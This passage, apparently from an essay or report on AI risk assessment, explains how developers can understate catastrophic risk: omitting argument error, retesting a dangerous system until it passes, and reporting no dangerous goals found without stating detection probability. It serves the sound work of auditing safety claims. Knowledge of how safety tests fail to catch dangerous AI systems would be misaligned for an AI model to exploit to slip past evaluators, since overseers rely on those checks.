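Another mistake is to report only the inner estimate, which leaves out argument error. If new evidence lowered that estimate to 0.1 percent, the same allowance for argument error that earlier raised 2 percent to 3.4 percent would still bring the overall risk to 1.6 percent. The developer would appear to meet its 0.1 percent ceiling when the overall risk was 16 times as high.

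Repeating a test until the system passes has a similar effect. A test that misses 4.9 percent of dangerous systems gives strong evidence the first time. If the developer makes only superficial changes after each failure and allows up to ten attempts, a dangerous system has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The ratio falls from 20 to 2.5, and a final pass lowers the risk only from 2 to 0.8 percent. The developer should therefore record every attempt and use a new test after each repair.

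Companies can also mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety, for instance by reporting that they found no dangerous goals without saying how likely their search was to find them if they existed. A developer that relies on old results has to show that they still apply to the system it is about to launch, because, as OpenAI accepts, what established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.
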